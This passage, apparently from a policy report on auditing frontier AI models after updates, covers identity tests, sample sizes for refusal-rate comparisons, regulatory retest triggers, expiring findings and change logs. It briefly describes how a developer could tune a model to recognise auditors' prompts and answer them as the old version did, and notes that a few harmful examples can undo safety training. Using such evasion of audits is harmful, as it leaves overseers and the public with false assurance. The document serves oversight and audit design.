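Resellers are probably the worst offenders. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a survey in which 45.8% of 24 reseller services failed an identity check, with one selling a small Chinese model as GPT-5. The leading developers have much less reason to swap models, but a determined one could defeat any of these tests. If it recognised the auditor's prompts, it could adjust the new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest hiding the checks among ordinary traffic from varied accounts and places. The attested hardware that Google used for its double-blind test would be more reliable, but it requires the developer's cooperation. Contracts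 are another obstacle. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it, so an auditor should get written permission first.

### How large a sample a comparison needs

An identity test can show that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. To find that out, the auditor has to retest the property that the original finding was about. Suppose that a model refused 96% of a fixed set of dangerous prompts during the audit and refuses 92% after an update. The share of dangerous prompts that it answers has doubled from 4% to 8%, even though the refusal rate has fallen by only four percentage points.

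With 500 prompts for each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 500 + 0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500), or about 1.5 percentage points. The four-point fall is about 2.7 standard errors, above the usual cut-off of 1.96. With 100 prompts for each version, the standard error is about 3.3 points and the same fall is only 1.2 standard errors, so the auditor would have to report no significant change.

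The larger test could also miss the change, because the observed rates vary from run to run. If the true rates are 96% and 92%, a comparison with 500 prompts will show a significant difference about 76% of the time, and one with 100 prompts about 22% of the time. An auditor who is told that a retest "found no significant difference" should therefore ask how small a difference the retest could reliably detect.

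Keeping the result for each prompt, rather than only the totals, makes the comparison more sensitive. In the larger test, the number of answered prompts rose from 20 to 40. If the new version answered all 20 prompts that the old version answered, then 20 prompts got worse and none got better, which would hardly ever happen by chance. If 30 got worse and 10 got better, the change is still about 3.2 standard errors.

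Frequent checks bring the opposite problem, false alarms. A weekly comparison with a 5% error rate would raise two or three a year for a model that never changed, and an hourly one would raise more than 400. Chauvin and colleagues dealt with this by counting a change only if the new behaviour lasted at least four days. An auditor can similarly repeat any comparison that suggests a change, using fresh samples, before drawing a conclusion. This takes longer and might miss a fault as brief as the worst period of Anthropic's routing trouble.

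### When a change requires a new test

A material change is one large enough that an earlier finding may no longer hold. Abraham and Bucknall complain that AI rules use words such as "material" and "substantial" without tying them to any measured change in behaviour. The existing rules differ mainly in who decides whether a change is material.

| Rule | What triggers it | What follows | Main gap |
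|---|---|---|---|
| California and Illinois laws | The developer releases a "substantially modified" model | A new transparency report | The developer decides what is substantial |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Another company modifies the model, using more than a third of the original training computation | That company takes on a provider's duties for the modification | Filters, prompts, tools and small amounts of fine-tuning don't count |
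| Change control plans for medical devices | The maker wants a change that the plan doesn't cover | Usually a new application to the regulator | The plan covers only changes that the maker foresaw |

The state laws let developers define what counts as a substantial modification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they don't have to write down a definition. An auditor can compare a large developer's definition with its record of changes and look for any that should have led to a report, though a vague definition would make this difficult.

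The European Commission's guideline has the advantage of setting a numerical threshold. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, another company would become responsible as a provider only if it used more than 10²⁵ to modify it. But computation is a poor measure of risk. Casper and colleagues reported that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost undo a model's safety training, and this takes a minute fraction of the original computation. The guideline is also meant for deciding which company is responsible, so an auditor would be wrong to use it to decide when the original developer must retest its own model. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is more relevant to that question, signatories should update their model report when they have reason to believe that their case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined.

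The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed approach. Makers of medical devices that contain AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the agreed method, which it had to commit to before knowing the test results.

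A frontier developer and its auditor could make a similar agreement. For instance, the developer could be allowed to edit the system prompt as long as the refusal rate on 500 private prompts fell by no more than three percentage points. The limit has to suit the size of the test. With 500 prompts and a refusal rate of 96%, the margin of error on a comparison is about 2.4 points, so whether a model met a one-point limit would depend mostly on chance. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,000 prompts for each version.

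Applying this idea to frontier models raises two difficulties. First, no regulator approves them before release as the FDA authorises devices, so the auditor would have to judge whether the plan was strict enough. Second, it is harder to name the important measures in advance for a frontier model than for a device that only reads heart scans. Nobody at OpenAI, for example, seems to have planned for an update that would make GPT-4o too agreeable.

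Abraham and Bucknall propose duties that depend on how a model has changed. A large shift in ability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in ordinary answers would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as a filter, a system prompt or a routing rule, would require a log entry within a fixed time, whether or not behaviour had changed. They give numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and accept that developers might tune their models to the reference tests while behaviour outside those tests drifts. Still, the proposal covers changes that do not trigger computation thresholds, and logging component changes would take little effort.

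### Findings that expire

Auditors can also tie each finding to the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list these conditions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, an auditor might report that filter version 2 blocked 99% of 2,000 dangerous requests, that this result applies to one checkpoint with all traffic passing through that filter, and that it expires on June 30. In the hypothetical release described under audit trails, the developer installed filter version 3 two days before its safety committee met. The finding would have lapsed when version 3 was installed, and the committee would have known that it had no current evidence about the filter.

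A lapsed finding may still be true. Version 3 may be better than version 2, but nobody has shown it yet. Readers could easily mistake a lapsed certificate for a sign of danger, which would give developers a reason to resist strict conditions or put off useful repairs. A short grace period for urgent fixes, followed by a retest, would reduce this problem.

The conditions must also be neither too strict nor too loose. A finding that lapsed whenever OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` changed would have lapsed almost immediately, even for the steadiest model name. A finding that lapsed only when the public name changed would have remained valid after GPT-4o's update. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how much change should call for a new certification. Conditions that name particular components and set a limit on measured behaviour seem the best available compromise.

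They would also match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an audit once or twice a year is enough. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover whatever can change from day to day, such as the configuration and the behaviour of the public service. An annual audit like the one in Illinois is frequent enough only for governance and safety culture, although a developer can agree to more. Someone also has to tell the public when a finding lapses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker showing each company's recent audit conclusions and update it after material changes.

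### What a useful change log contains

All of this depends on the auditor finding out about changes. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study publish a change log, but the logs mostly cover new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) document changes in the behaviour of particular versions, and two mark the changes that affect safety. From the cases above, an auditor would want each entry to give:

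- the component that changed, with its old and new version numbers, and the hash of the weights if they changed
- the times at which the change began and ended, since some changes last only days
- the share of traffic it affected, and on which products, cloud services and regions
- the reason for it and the effect that the developer expected
- the tests that staff ran before and after, with the number of prompts and links to the full records
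- the person who approved it, and the findings or published claims that it might affect.

The share of traffic is easy to leave out, but it was important in both of Anthropic's cases. Each fault affected different users at different times, so together they looked like random variation. The log should also include changes that seem unrelated to the model. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, 2025, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load balancing adjustment, because the adjustment was routine. A log limited to changes that staff considered important would have omitted that adjustment.

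The developer can keep the full log in its audit trail, show it to the auditor, and publish only the entries for changes that affect customers or published claims. The auditor can then compare the full log with the results of an independent identity test. If the test detects a lasting change on a day with no log entry, either the test gave a false alarm or the log is incomplete.

### Retesting everything or only what changed

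The obvious way to save work is to retest only the part that changed. A full set of safety tests for a frontier model includes weeks of specialist work, which no developer could repeat for every edit to a system prompt. Some results also clearly remain valid after some changes. For example, a new filter can't alter the score on a hacking test that the developer ran with the filters off.

Changes to a model can have effects where nobody expects them. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and then asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their test could usually detect a change in the model's prose as well, though this doesn't show that the change was harmful. The instruction in Claude Code, which was meant to make the model less wordy, did do harm by making it worse at programming. Anthropic's compiler fault similarly came to light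 after engineers removed an old workaround that they believed they no longer needed.

Cost is a weaker objection to automated tests than to human ones. Anthropic now runs a broad set of automated tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, so at least one leading developer considers this affordable. It would be sensible to run the automated tests after every change to the weights or configuration, and to save expert red-teaming and laboratory studies for new weights, new tools and any automated result that moves by more than its margin of error. For changes to serving software, which isn't supposed to affect the answers at all, an identity test before and after is cheaper and probably more sensitive than a benchmark.

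Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates lowers the model's refusal rate on dangerous prompts by half a percentage point, every update stays within a three-point limit, but the rate falls from 96% to 91%. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor examined as well as with its immediate predecessor. This requires keeping the audited checkpoint, its configuration and its results for as long as anyone relies on the finding.
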